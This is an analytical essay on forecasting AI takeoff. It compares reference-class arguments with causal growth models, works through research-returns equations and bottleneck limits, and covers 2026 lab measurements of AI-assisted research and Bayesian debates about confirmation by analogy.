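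*The Outside View isn't magic* (2017) argues that such disputes end once we have a good causal model. Its example is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Schools rewarded for higher test scores may raise them without teaching children more. But central banks try to influence GDP, and shoe factories don't fake their sales to move interest rates. We could keep trading examples for and against the law, but knowing the mechanism settles the matter. People distort a measure when they gain by it and can noticeably change it, and no single factory can noticeably change GDP.

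The same post expresses doubt that any mechanism links Hanson's transitions. It argues that each has a reasonable local explanation and that so few points could fit a pattern by coincidence. A commenter replies that the post gives no strong reason to rule out a common cause, and suggests that changes in how innovations spread could be one. Hanson himself gives this explanation, and there is some weak evidence for it.

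Kokotajlo's *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021) proposes that people stop using the term "outside view". He has heard it applied to extending a trend, averaging several methods, deferring to experts, and doubting a claim because it sounds like science fiction. He guesses that only about 20% of uses involve a reference class. He mainly worries that these other methods benefit from the good reputation that reference classes have earned. For cases that are few or only loosely similar, he prefers the word "analogy".

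One reviewer thinks a permanent ban goes too far and would rather ask people what they mean. Another reader keeps both terms because looking at patterns differs from looking at mechanisms. Kokotajlo's advice is useful here even without a ban, because calling the argument from farming and industry an analogy makes it obvious that the success of British cost forecasts doesn't support it.

### Hammers and hemlock

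Hanson argues that everyone who reasons about the world uses some details and ignores others, so he rejects the claim that he compares surfaces while Yudkowsky studies causes. He calls such a selection an abstraction, and for him the question is whether the chosen details suit the purpose. For example, to work out how hard a hammer hits, we need its length and the mass of its head. To decide whether to hold it up in a thunderstorm, we need to know that it is long and conducts electricity. If we want to display it on a wall, the details that matter are its colour and texture, even though these seem superficial.

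For AI, Hanson prefers the abstractions of growth economics, because thousands of researchers have spent decades trying them out on other problems. MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Test Near, Apply Far* summarises his rule as making sure that abstractions are useful for nearby things before applying them to distant ones. Hanson writes in *Vet Abstractions* that his main criticism of discussions of AI risk is that people fail to do this.

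Yudkowsky, in *Whence Your Abstractions?*, answers that we still have to ask where an abstraction came from. Hanson had said that volume and mass determine how hard a hammer is to carry in a tool kit. Yudkowsky adds shape, since a thin pin ten feet long has very little volume but is awkward to pack. We notice this by imagining trying to fit the pin into the kit. Causal reasoning tells us which features to compare, and Hanson relied on it before he compared anything. Yudkowsky also thinks that using one word, "singularity", for human brains, farming, industry and AI is "very nearly to finish your thesis right there".

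*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* makes a similar point about nuclear weapons. Hardly anyone would use the record of economic eras to judge whether a single bomb could wipe out humanity. But we know the record is irrelevant only because we have thought about what a bomb does.

Yudkowsky is right about this, and both of the philosophical accounts we are using support him. Bartha asks what connects the features within the source case, and Norton asks for a fact that covers both cases. Kokotajlo quotes a passage from the early literature on the outside view that already requires the cases to be "similar in relevant respects". People rarely argue about which respects are relevant for essays and railways, so the causal judgement is easy to overlook.

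However, causal reasoning depends on past cases too. Yudkowsky compares two ways of predicting that Socrates will die if he drinks hemlock. One is to observe that Socrates is human and that hemlock has killed other humans. The other is to study his biochemistry and work out that a chemical in the hemlock will stop his nerves from controlling his muscles. A chemist could do this without having seen a poisoning, but only after seeing how a great many other molecules behave.

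A causal forecast is also an argument from similar cases, but it draws on cases of each part of the new thing, and there may be far more of those. In a reply to Hanson, Yudkowsky writes that causal models can handle something new if it consists of sufficiently similar parts in a new structure. Before anyone sent a rocket to the moon, for example, people had burned plenty of fuel and watched plenty of objects fall.

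We can judge a causal forecast of AI takeoff by asking how many good cases there are for each part and how well we understand the way the parts fit together. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) discusses human evolution, Moore's law and the progress of chess programs as evidence of how much ability extra effort brings. These are a few dissimilar cases, and human intelligence evolved only once. The paper proposes that each side write down the returns on effort it assumes, so that it can state which assumptions history has already ruled out. This is a good proposal because, without it, people can choose precedents for a causal forecast almost as freely as for an analogy.

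Well-tested abstractions can also fail in a new setting. Hanson pointed to his own growth model, in which computers do the work of employees. Like most economists, he treated labour as a single quantity that combines the number of workers with how fast they think. Yudkowsky objected that a hundred times as many researchers are not equivalent to researchers who think a hundred times as fast, just as nine women cannot have a baby in one month. The simplification does little harm in an ordinary economy, where everyone thinks at roughly the same speed, but in a forecast about AI it hides one of the main things in dispute. Hanson agreed that it would be reasonable to treat speed differently in the research part of the model.

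### Whose predictions came true?

The debaters also disagreed about how AI would develop, and we can check some of those predictions.

| Question | Hanson | Yudkowsky | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a huge hand-written store of facts, a promising route to AI? | Yes | No | Favours Yudkowsky: language models surpassed it without using it |
| What will come first, AI or computer copies of human brains? | Brain copies, by a small margin | AI | Favours Yudkowsky |
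| Can developers easily reuse advances from other AI systems? | Yes, once designs converge | No, the designs differ too much | Favours Hanson: most language models share one basic design, the transformer |
| What matters most for progress? | Knowledge and computing power | A few deep insights about design | Favours Hanson on computing power; disputed on insights |
| Does AI need the knowledge that people have accumulated? | Yes | Mostly not | Mixed |

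The last row is mixed because AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program, reached superhuman strength at the board game Go without studying human games, while language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing. Since then, developers have also trained language models on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, where the models learn from their own attempts. This restores some support for Yudkowsky's view, although the models still begin with human text.

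Hanson's most important success is probably on computing power. Between 2012 and 2020, the computing power that developers used to train leading systems doubled about every six months, growing roughly 65,000-fold. Yudkowsky had guessed that a desktop computer from 2008 could run a mind about as capable as a human's. That may still be true, but someone who relied on this guess would not have expected progress to depend on so much hardware.

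Readers who have gone back over the debate disagree about who did better. Hanson comes out slightly ahead in one detailed tally, while other readers think Yudkowsky does. The debate is hard to score partly because the debaters often left their predictions vague. Yudkowsky later said that systems like GPT-3, which have a simple design and broad abilities, had shown him to be right against Hanson, but it is hard to find a clear prediction of such systems in the posts.

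We also can't use the score to judge which method is better, because neither debater kept to one. Yudkowsky rejected Cyc on causal grounds, arguing that if we replaced its English words with random labels, we would find that it understood almost nothing about the world. But he expected advances to be hard to share largely because the AI programs of 2008 had so little in common. He was assuming that a current pattern would continue even after its causes changed, which he had warned against. Hanson did better on this question by looking at earlier technologies such as cars, which began in many forms and settled into a few. He also had a causal explanation, which was that a design becomes more useful as more people adopt it. On brain copies, however, he accepted the slow progress of AI at face value and relied on older researchers who thought success was decades away.

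Both also missed something in their shared list of feasible routes to machine intelligence, which names hand-coded programs and copies of human brains. Today's systems fit neither description well, because developers write a learning procedure and most of the systems' abilities come from training.

A fair test of the two methods would require a large set of old forecasts, sorted by method and chosen without regard to how they turned out. Hanson has asked for one. Yudkowsky instead mentions people who foresaw the internet or the effects of nuclear weapons by thinking about causes, while others assumed that nothing unprecedented would happen. We remember those forecasters because they were right, so their successes don't show how often reasoning from causes works.

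Events since 2008 have hardly tested the central disagreement. Suppose Yudkowsky had put the chance of a sudden leap to overwhelming power at 10% and Hanson had put it at 1%, each spread evenly over a century. The chance of seeing no such leap between 2008 and 2026 would be 98.2% on Yudkowsky's figures and 99.8% on Hanson's, a likelihood ratio of only 1.02 in Hanson's favour.

We can learn a little more from how AI has developed. The leading systems come from large companies with vast hardware and constant public attention, which makes an unnoticed machine in a basement a less likely starting point. But these systems became broadly capable much sooner than the researchers Hanson trusted in 2008 expected, and they now do some of the work of building their successors, which was the condition Yudkowsky cared about most. We have to measure how strongly this work feeds back into further progress,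 and neither debater could have known the answer in 2008.

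## How do causal models forecast AI takeoff, and how much history is in them?

Yudkowsky proposed in 2013 that each side in the debate write down the returns on effort it assumes. Growth economists already had equations for this, linking research to technology and technology to output. A forecaster who applies them to AI gets a causal model, which computes a forecast from stated mechanisms and their estimated strengths. In most of these models, the forecast depends on whether each improvement in technology makes the next one come sooner.

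### Research that improves the researchers

Let A be the level of some technology. For AI, we can think of A as the efficiency of software, so that when A doubles, the same computers can run twice as many AI systems. Let L be research effort, such as the number of researchers. The core equation is

growth rate of A = L^λ × A^(−β)

(A constant in front would set the unit of time, but it makes no difference to what follows.)

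The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers makes technology, A, grow twice as fast. If λ is 0.7, it makes A grow only 1.6 times as fast, perhaps because some researchers repeat each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the same researchers make A grow half as fast once A has doubled.

For A to grow at a steady rate, L^λ has to rise as fast as A^β. Technology then doubles λ/β times for each doubling of research effort, so λ/β is the returns to research. For the American economy, Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate of 0.32 from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) reports that the same researchers found the United States must double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth constant. Together,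 the two figures imply 0.32 doublings of technology every 13 years, or growth of about 1.7% a year.

Now suppose that AI does all the research, on a fixed stock of computers.

1. When A doubles, the computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so L rises in proportion to A.
2. Replacing L with A in the equation gives a growth rate of A^λ × A^(−β), or A^(λ−β).
3. If λ is larger than β, growth speeds up as A rises. If λ is smaller, growth slows down. Progress therefore accelerates only if the returns to research are above 1.

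If λ = 1 and β = 0.8, the growth rate is proportional to A^0.2. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, or about 1.15, so the next doubling takes about 13% less time. If β is 1.2 instead, each doubling takes about 15% more time than the last.

| β | Returns to research | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Ten doublings in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 10.4 months | 6.9 months | 5.8 years |
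| 0.98 | 1.02 | 11.8 months | 11.4 months | 9.4 years |
| 1 | 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.02 | 0.98 | 12.2 months | 12.7 months | 10.7 years |
| 1.2 | 0.83 | 13.8 months | 20.9 months | 20.2 years |

With β = 0.8, infinitely many doublings would take only 7.7 years, so some limit would have to stop the acceleration before then.

The feedback matters even when returns are below 1. With β = 1.2, the AI researchers achieve ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, in about 20 years. A human team of fixed size, starting at the same pace and facing the same difficulty, would need about 3,200 years, because ideas would become harder to find and nothing would offset that.

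Two technologies can also reinforce each other. Suppose AI systems improve both software and chips, and research effort rises in proportion to each. If λ is 1 for both, the returns add up. With returns of 0.6 for software and 0.7 for chips, neither would accelerate alone, but together they would, because the total of 1.3 is above 1. The loop through chips is slower in practice, because manufacturers have to make the better chips before AI can run on them.

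### From the laboratory to the economy

Much of the later work on AI and explosive growth builds on Davidson's 2021 report, which examined what different growth models imply if machines can replace human labour. Davidson found that in most papers forecasting world output to 2100, the modeller chooses a growth rate for technology, usually a constant one, rather than explaining it, and takes population from United Nations projections. A forecast of steady growth from such a model therefore mostly restates the modeller's assumptions, which come from the record of the last century.

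Davidson also cites a survey in which every expert thought it 90% likely that output per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average up to 2100. The average forecast was 2.1%. But the survey gave them growth rates only for 1900 to 2000. It left out the longer history of accelerating growth, did not mention any mechanism, such as advanced AI, that might cause another acceleration, and had no question about explosive growth. The result is fair evidence of what economists expect when they think about the twentieth century, but weaker evidence of what they would say about AI that could do all human work.

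Models that include the core equation do explain technology, and they don't predict steady growth indefinitely. If people remain the only researchers, their number will grow more slowly as population growth slows. With returns of 0.32, increasing research effort by 1% a year makes technology grow by only about 0.3% a year. Davidson concludes that stagnation and explosive growth are both plausible this century. The equation can produce either, depending on whether people can turn extra output into extra researchers.

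Erdil and Besiroglu make three arguments for explosive growth. The first is the argument from increasing returns, in which AI does the research and also all other work. If doubling the machines and AI workers doubles output, and the technology from twice the research effort raises it by a further 2^0.32, output rises by a factor of 2 × 1.25, or 2.5. In symbols, the condition for accelerating growth is

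λ/β + k > 1

where k is how many times output doubles when machines and AI workers double and technology stays the same. With k = 1, the left-hand side is 1.32. This is why growth can accelerate across a whole economy even though 0.32 is far too low for research to accelerate by itself.

The second argument leaves out technological progress altogether and asks only how cheaply people could build more AI workers. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, growth exceeds 30% a year if

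cost of one AI worker ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

where s is the share of output that people save and invest. They estimate the cost as follows.

1. A human brain performs roughly 3 × 10²² operations a year.
2. A dollar's worth of AI hardware performs about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations a year.
3. Dividing the first figure by the second gives about $15,000 of hardware for each AI worker.

At that price, growth passes 30% if people save at least 20% of output, a normal rate for a Western country. But this result depends heavily on the guess about how much computation the brain does. If an AI worker needed ten times as much, it would cost $150,000, and people would have to save everything they produced. If chips became ten times cheaper instead, saving 4% would be enough. The estimate also assumes that software uses computation as efficiently as the brain does.

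The third argument does not depend on lasting feedback. If automation raised output tenfold over eight years and then had no further effect, growth would still average 33% a year in those years.

Robin Hanson has also built such a model. In his 2001 model, which Erdil and Besiroglu describe, expensive AI first does the jobs where it has the greatest advantage over people, and eventually does most jobs. Growth rises from 4.3% a year to roughly the rate at which computing improves, about 40% a year, so the economy doubles about every two years. Hanson's other method, based on past growth modes, gives a doubling time of about two weeks, around one-fiftieth as long.

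### How much depends on exact values?

The Foundation for American Innovation's essay, written in response to Davidson and to Erdil and Besiroglu, objects that in these models growth eventually fades if returns are slightly below a critical value, while output goes to infinity if they are slightly above it. The essay argues that nobody can measure returns precisely enough to know which case applies, and that explosive growth follows trivially once the modeller assumes returns are above the critical value.

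This is a good reason to ignore the infinities, but it matters much less for the next few decades. In the table above, returns of 1.02 and 0.98 lead to opposite results in the very long run, but the first thousandfold improvement takes 9.4 years at 1.02 and 10.7 at 0.98. With returns of 1.02, the curve would take 73 years to reach infinity. Small errors in the returns have small effects on any forecast that stops after a fixed number of doublings. Larger errors do matter. The same thousandfold improvement takes 5.8 years with returns of 1.25 and 20 years with returns of 0.83, and present estimates can't rule out either.

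The essay also predicts that the 0.32 will drift towards zero unless there is a major technological breakthrough, because output has diminishing returns to workers of any kind. Its example is Qatar, where a nearly unlimited supply of migrant workers has made each additional worker worth very little. However, Qatar added workers without doubling its machines, buildings and everything else. Erdil and Besiroglu's k describes what happens when machines and workers increase together, so Qatar is weak evidence about k.

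A stronger version of the objection is that the 0.32 comes from an economy in which research effort rose gradually over several decades. An economist who uses it for AI takeoff may be applying it to a thousandfold increase in a few years. Erdil and Besiroglu accept this point. One of their two reasons for not trusting their own estimate of about even odds is that it requires "extrapolating economic models beyond their empirically validated domains".

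### Tasks that resist automation

If AI speeds up nine-tenths of a process and the remaining tenth takes as long as before, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) uses this fact about algorithms to argue that a single bottleneck could hold back a self-improving AI. For example, even if many parts of chip production became faster, people might still have to wait for new mines and factories.

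For research as a whole, the limit is

1 / (share of the work that AI cannot speed up)

The limit rises as AI automates more of the work. It is 10 at 90% automation and 100 at 99%, and at 100% the formula gives no limit. The objection is therefore very strong against forecasts of explosive growth from AI that only assists people. If AI can do everything a person can, the objection holds only if there is a reason to expect that some task will still hold up the work, such as an experiment that takes a year however clever the experimenter is.

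The Foundation for American Innovation suggests that people may also keep some tasks that machines can do. Machines can already pour coffee, but a barista in Washington earns $17.47 an hour because richer customers want a person to do it. As automated goods become cheaper, people spend a larger share of their income on work that still needs human labour, and the whole economy's growth depends increasingly on these sectors, where productivity rises slowly. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

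Trammell and Korinek also expect some demand for human workers to survive, in childcare, sport, the arts and religious services. But they describe a case in which this does not prevent rapid growth. In this case, machines can build more machines without human help, but consumer goods still need people, who receive a constant two-thirds of the revenue from those goods. If the stock of machines grows by 40% a year, the production of consumer goods grows by about 12% a year (1.4^(1/3) = 1.12). They call this an edge case because it depends on people and machines combining in one particular way. If consumers could hardly replace human services with anything else, the need for human workers would limit growth much more.

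Erdil and Besiroglu criticize many objections of this kind for lacking numbers. A critic who argues that energy, land or the need for human baristas will limit growth should specify whether the limit is 5% a year or 50%, because the threshold for explosive growth is only 30%, and even 29% growth would transform the world.

### Do ideas get too hard to find?

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish go first and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it produced fewer than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold, and Moore's law continued only because the industry vastly increased its research.

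Thorstad adds that using AI systems as researchers would not remove the problem, since the growing difficulty is "a feature of problems, not agents". More capable researchers would still have fewer easy discoveries left to make.

But the core equation already includes this difficulty, as β. Falling productivity shows that β is above zero, but acceleration depends on whether β is smaller than λ. In Thorstad's own figures for Moore's law, doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 makes about 21.5 doublings. Productivity fell eighteenfold while the pace held steady, so research effort rose eighteenfold, or about 4.2 doublings. Dividing 21.5 by 4.2 gives returns of about 5. Chips are a clear case of ideas getting harder to find, as Thorstad says, but their returns were still far above the 1 that a feedback loop would need.

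Those returns may not last. Thorstad points out that transistors are now only about ten times as wide as an atom, and that a chip overheats if it uses too much energy. Near a physical limit, β would rise sharply. To make a forecast, we would then need to know how many doublings remain before the limit, which we can't work out from an average over the past forty years.

Thorstad's objection to the link between A and L is harder to answer. The model assumes that better technology produces proportionally more research effort. The philosopher David Chalmers similarly assumed that more intelligent systems are proportionally better at designing intelligent systems, and supported this by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the beginning of computing, when discoveries were easy. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil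 reservoir modelling, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear improvements in performance.

We can put this into the model by letting research effort rise as A^θ. Acceleration then requires θ × λ/β > 1. With θ = 0.5, the returns (λ/β) would have to be above 2.

If A measures efficiency, however, there is reason to expect θ to be close to 1 even if the systems become no more intelligent, because doubling efficiency lets the same computers run twice as many copies of an AI researcher. But AI researchers also need computers for their experiments. If the number of copies doubles and the number of experiments stays the same, effective research effort will less than double.

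Thorstad's conclusion is also narrow, disputing only the claim that AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Thorstad writes that weaker economic claims, "while highly contentious, merit serious consideration". By contrast, the Foundation for American Innovation expects an intelligence explosion and a large rise in the pace of change in its essay, but finds it hard to imagine growth ever staying at 30% a year for long.

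### What the models take from history

Causal models draw on the past in at least three places. One is the returns to research. The estimates above range from 0.32 for the whole American economy to about 5 for computer chips, and a forecaster has to decide which of these cases AI research resembles. The economy-wide figure implies that AI research will slow down without more people or computers, while the figure for chips implies that it will accelerate rapidly. Choosing between them is a judgement like choosing a reference class, although the forecaster can also measure AI research directly as it goes on.

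The models also need a value for substitutability, which is how easily machines can replace workers, and their choices mostly depart from the historical record. Trammell and Korinek cite evidence that labour and capital are currently complements, or close to it, so extra machines are worth little without people to use them. The models get explosive growth by assuming that AI will change this.

Hanson's formula for combining growth modes also shows how much depends on the assumption. In a simple example, people and machines have equal weight and start at one unit each, and the machines then increase to 100.

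| | a | Output with 1 unit of machines | Output with 100 units | Output with unlimited machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines mostly need people | −1 | 1 | 1.98 | 2 |
| Machines can mostly replace people | 0.5 | 1 | 30 | Unlimited |

Two centuries of data on tractors and looms describe the top row. A causal model of AI takeoff assumes the bottom row or something stronger, and only evidence about what AI systems can do supports that assumption.

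Modellers also use history to choose the form of their equations. Erdil and Besiroglu favour models that contain the core equation because these can explain three facts about the past. Growth accelerated while technology limited population, it stopped accelerating when population growth slowed, and no economy at the frontier has grown for long at much more than about 3% a year, which is also roughly the fastest that populations have grown. It is useful to explain all three with one equation, but the fit is a weaker test of the models than it looks, because economists already knew these facts when they chose among models and the figures behind the earliest acceleration are very poor.

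Other growth patterns fit recent history too. The Foundation for American Innovation cites work by the economist Thomas Philippon, in which productivity rises by a constant amount each year instead of a constant percentage. In his account, that amount has changed only once in the United States in the past 130 years, around 1930, after factories had adopted electricity. If productivity starts at 1, it reaches 1.40 after 20 years if it rises by 0.02 a year and 1.49 if it grows by 2% a year, so a historian with imperfect data could easily confuse the two patterns. After 100 years, the figures are 3.0 and 7.2.

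In Philippon's equation, a new general-purpose technology increases the amount added to productivity each year, but percentage growth then declines again as productivity rises. The essay therefore predicts that AI will produce a fast but temporary speed-up. A forecaster who describes the same history with a different equation can reach a different conclusion about AI.

### The extrapolator's circle

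Causal models take relationships that economists measured in human research and apply them to research by AI. The philosopher Daniel Steel, in *Across the Boundaries* (2008), calls the general problem with this step the extrapolator's circle. Toxicologists test chemicals on rats because they cannot test them on people. To rely on the results, they need to know that a chemical works the same way in people as in rats, but if they already knew how it works in people, they would not need to test it on rats.

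Steel's solution is to compare the mechanism only at the stages where the two cases are likely to differ. Aflatoxin B1, a poison from mould that grows on peanuts and maize, causes liver cancer in rats but hardly ever in mice. In both animals, liver enzymes turn the poison into a compound that damages DNA, and other enzymes then make that compound harmless. Mice are much better at the second step. To find out which animal better predicts the effect on people, toxicologists can concentrate on this part of the process instead of tracing everything that happens between a meal and a tumour. Here the human liver turns out to be more like a rat's.

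Comparing a late stage is especially useful, because an early difference matters only if it changes what comes later. For example, if rats and people absorb different amounts of aflatoxin from food, the difference will affect how much DNA damage they have.

We can divide the research loop into stages in the same way.

| Stage | Is AI likely to differ from people here? | Useful measurement |
|---|---|---|
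| Better technology leads to more research effort | Yes, because developers can run more copies as soon as software improves | Effective research effort from a fixed stock of computers |
| More effort leads to more ideas (λ) | Yes, because copies of one system may repeat each other's mistakes, or may coordinate better than people | Progress when a laboratory doubles its AI researchers and changes little else |
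| Ideas become harder to find (β) | Less likely, because the difficulty belongs mainly to the problem | Progress per unit of effort over several years |
| Ideas make technology better | No, because a better algorithm works equally well whoever found it | None needed |

If growing difficulty belongs to the problem and not the agent, as Thorstad suggests, evidence about β from human researchers carries over to AI researchers working on the same problem. λ depends much more on who is doing the research, so the human evidence about it is weaker. The forecast depends on the ratio of the two, so it can be no better than our knowledge of λ.

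Steel's method works best for qualitative conclusions. Comparing livers gives toxicologists good reason to think that aflatoxin causes cancer in people, but they can't use it to predict how many cases a given dose will cause. Similarly, the stages above give good reason to think that AI that does research will speed research up. But whether progress accelerates depends on whether a number is above or below 1, and we can only find that out by measuring AI research.

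### What laboratories measured in late 2026

Two leading developers published such measurements in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, covers inputs such as the use of AI agents, how researchers spend their time, and outputs such as lines of code, experiments and a capability index. In October, OpenAI's agents completed without help an estimated 46% of their assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

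The average covers tasks with very different results. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks for running finished models. The heaviest users among OpenAI's researchers spent up to $23,000 a day on agents.

The bottleneck formula gives a rough upper limit on how much a 46% success rate could speed up research. If these tasks made up all of AI research and the agents finished 46% of them instantly, with nobody needing to check the results, research could go at most 1/0.54, or 1.85, times as fast. The real effect is probably smaller at present, because people have to check the work, and research also includes longer tasks and waiting for experiments. At a 92% success rate, the same calculation gives a limit of 12.5 times as fast. The effect of doubling the success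 rate therefore depends heavily on the starting rate.

A month earlier, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reported no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI was automating some parts of it. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate.

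In an interview on 29 November, the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) explains that he meant AI systems helping scientists to design, train and debug their successors. He gave no figure, and the head of a company has reasons to make its progress sound exciting, so his remark deserves less weight than the October measurements.

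The two statements need not contradict each other. If ideas are getting harder to find, research effort has to keep rising to maintain a steady pace of progress. With λ = 1 and β = 0.8, effort must rise by 74% for each doubling of technology. AI could supply most of that increase, and so be a major factor in progress, without making the curve steeper.

If both statements are true, they count mildly against rapid acceleration, because the more AI has contributed to a steady rate of progress, the lower the returns to research effort must be. Suppose a laboratory's software doubles in efficiency every year for three years. If effective research effort, from people and AI together, rose fourfold, then technology doubled three times while effort doubled twice, and the returns are 3/2. If AI had contributed so much that effort rose sixteenfold, or four doublings, the returns would be only 3/4.

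Neither company's headline figures are enough for this calculation. A forecaster needs the change in effective research effort and the change in technology over the same period, with the effect of added computing power removed. Removing that effect is difficult because laboratories have been buying far more computing power at the same time. Google credited the above-trend score of Gemini 4 Argon partly to more computing power, and a capability index rises when a company trains a larger model with existing methods. OpenAI's lines of code and numbers of experiments belong to earlier stages of the loop, and both could grow tenfold while the software improved no faster than before. The steel example suggests measuring a late stage, such as how much less computing power a laboratory needs each year to train a model of the same ability.

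## How should history and causal models be weighed together?

Forecasters can count the same history twice when they combine a causal model with an argument from past transitions. The obvious method is to multiply the model's odds by the likelihood ratio of the historical evidence. But the model's builders, like everyone else, already knew the history, so the model's odds may already reflect it.

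### Can a known fact raise a probability?

In Bayesian terms, evidence E supports a hypothesis H if, given our background knowledge K,

P(H | E and K) > P(H | K)

The facts in an analogy are usually already part of a forecaster's background knowledge, K. Anyone who forecasts the effects of AI has heard of the Industrial Revolution, so adding it to K doesn't change the probability they assign to a hypothesis. Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence.

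We could adopt a rule that a good analogy raises a probability even without new facts. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen objected that people who follow such rules will accept bets that are certain to lose. Suppose a forecaster gives a tenfold rise in growth a 30% chance today, and the rule will raise this to 46% tomorrow after another look at the same facts. Today the forecaster will sell a ticket for $30 that pays $100 if growth rises tenfold. Tomorrow the forecaster will buy it back for $46, losing $16 whether or not growth rises tenfold.

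The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three solutions. One is to use the analogy only to set the starting probability. A new hypothesis has no probability yet, and an analogy can justify giving it more than a negligible one. The starting probability matters because a hypothesis that starts at one in a million is still at only one in ten thousand after evidence with a likelihood ratio of 100. An analogy can be used this way only once, so Hanson could use past transitions to set a starting probability in 1998, but someone who has held a view on explosive growth for years cannot.

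Another response is to let people revise their starting probabilities when they realise they have overlooked something. The experts in the survey that Davidson cites, who saw only twentieth-century growth rates, could reasonably change their forecasts after seeing the longer record. No rule fixes the size of the revision, so nobody can plan bets around it, but nobody can check whether it was too large either. Nappo (2022) argues in *Confirmation by analogy* that Bayesians can represent support from analogy more systematically, and that supporting analogies largely meet Mary Hesse's criteria.

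The last response is to go and make new observations of the source. Philosophers have argued about this mostly in connection with black holes.

### Black holes in the laboratory

Stephen Hawking calculated in the mid-1970s that black holes should give off faint heat radiation. Nobody can check this directly, because the radiation from any observable black hole would be millions of times colder than the background radiation of space. In 1981, the physicist William Unruh pointed out that fluids could behave similarly. If water drains from a bath faster than sound travels through it, sound from below the drain can't get back up, much as light can't escape from a black hole. The equations for these fluid systems, called "dumb holes", have the same form as Hawking's. In 2016, Jeff Steinhauer reported the equivalent of Hawking's radiation in an extremely cold gas.

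Dardashti, Thebault and Winsberg argue in *Confirmation via Analogue Simulation* that experiments on fluid analogues of black holes could confirm that real black holes radiate. The experiments produce new evidence, so the problem of old evidence doesn't arise. But they require an argument that the effect doesn't depend on what the system is made of. Finding the effect in several different fluids would support that argument.

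Dardashti, Hartmann and colleagues (2016), in *Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments*, put the argument in Bayesian form. Let X be the assumption that small-scale physics makes no difference to the effect, and M the claim that Hawking's model describes black holes. If X makes both M and the fluid model more probable, then seeing the effect in a fluid raises the probability of M. They also prove that the support levels off as experimenters try more kinds of fluid. At best the experiments can make X certain, so they can raise the probability of M by no more than

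P(not X) × (P(M | X) − P(M | not X))

Crowther, Linnemann and Wüthrich (2018), in *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments*, object that this assumes what it is supposed to show. The experiments can establish that anything Hawking's model describes will radiate, but not that the model describes black holes. They imagine a dualist who gives a 1% chance to functionalism, the view that anything organised in the right way is conscious. By the same Bayesian reasoning, each conscious human the dualist meets should make the dualist more confident that the population of China, taken as a single system, is conscious. The dualist would reasonably object that meeting humans is irrelevant to that question.

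*On the Limits of Experimental Knowledge* (2019) replies that an argument can't be circular in the usual sense if its conclusion goes beyond its premises, as every inductive conclusion does. The worry remains, though the reply is right about the word "circular". Bartha (2022) states the objection more clearly in *Prospects for Analogue Confirmation*, and we can add some numbers to that version.

Someone tosses a fair coin to decide what to put in two boxes. If it lands heads, both boxes get a coin that lands heads 80% of the time. If it lands tails, both get a coin that lands tails 80% of the time. They take one box away, and we toss the coin from the other. If ours lands heads, the chance that the missing box holds a heads-biased coin rises from 50% to 80%. If they had made a separate toss for each box, the chance would have stayed at 50%. Our toss is evidence about the missing box only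 because we know that one toss decided both. *How to Think About Indirect Confirmation* reaches a similar conclusion in general terms, and explains the cases where such inferences work by the principle that correlated things often have a common cause.

Sometimes we know that a single rule covers both cases. In the nineteenth century, the engineer William Froude worked out how to test ships with small models. If a model is 1/25 as long as the ship and moves at 1/5 of its speed, the resistance from waves and eddies on the full-sized ship will be 25³, or 15,625, times as great. Shipbuilders could rely on this rule because they could test it on both models and ships. Nobody has such a test for black holes, so Crowther and colleagues seem right that the fluid experiments give little support as things stand. *What is so special about analogue simulations?* (2022) defends the intermediate view that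 the experiments support qualified conclusions about black holes.

### New evidence about old economies

Economic historians still get new evidence about past economic transitions. In the past decade they have analysed thousands of radiocarbon dates from foraging societies and revised their estimates of English productivity. This evidence can support a general claim about growth, which may then support a forecast about AI.

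To see how much, let X be the claim that growth speeds up whenever extra output leads to extra research, and let M be the forecast that AI will raise growth tenfold. The table compares two forecasters. All the numbers are invented.

| | Expects AI to do nearly all work | Doubts that AI can do research alone |
|---|---|---|
| P(X) | 50% | 50% |
| P(M \| X) | 50% | 12% |
| P(M \| not X) | 10% | 10% |
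| P(M) before new historical evidence | 30% | 11% |
| P(M) if historians prove X | 50% | 12% |

Even a complete proof of the general claim changes the first forecaster's estimate by 20 percentage points and the second's by one. The difference comes from P(M | X), which depends on what AI can do.

Linnemann and Wüthrich (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, argue that when a result depends this heavily on starting assumptions, physicists treat it as a reason for more research, not as confirmation. Their example is gravitational waves, ripples in space from colliding black holes and other dense objects, which detectors have picked up since 2015. Astronomers first estimated each collision's properties separately, assuming almost nothing in advance. Once they had a catalogue of collisions, they used it to choose the starting probabilities for each one. In one case, this lowered a black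 hole's estimated mass from 45 to 38 times that of the sun.

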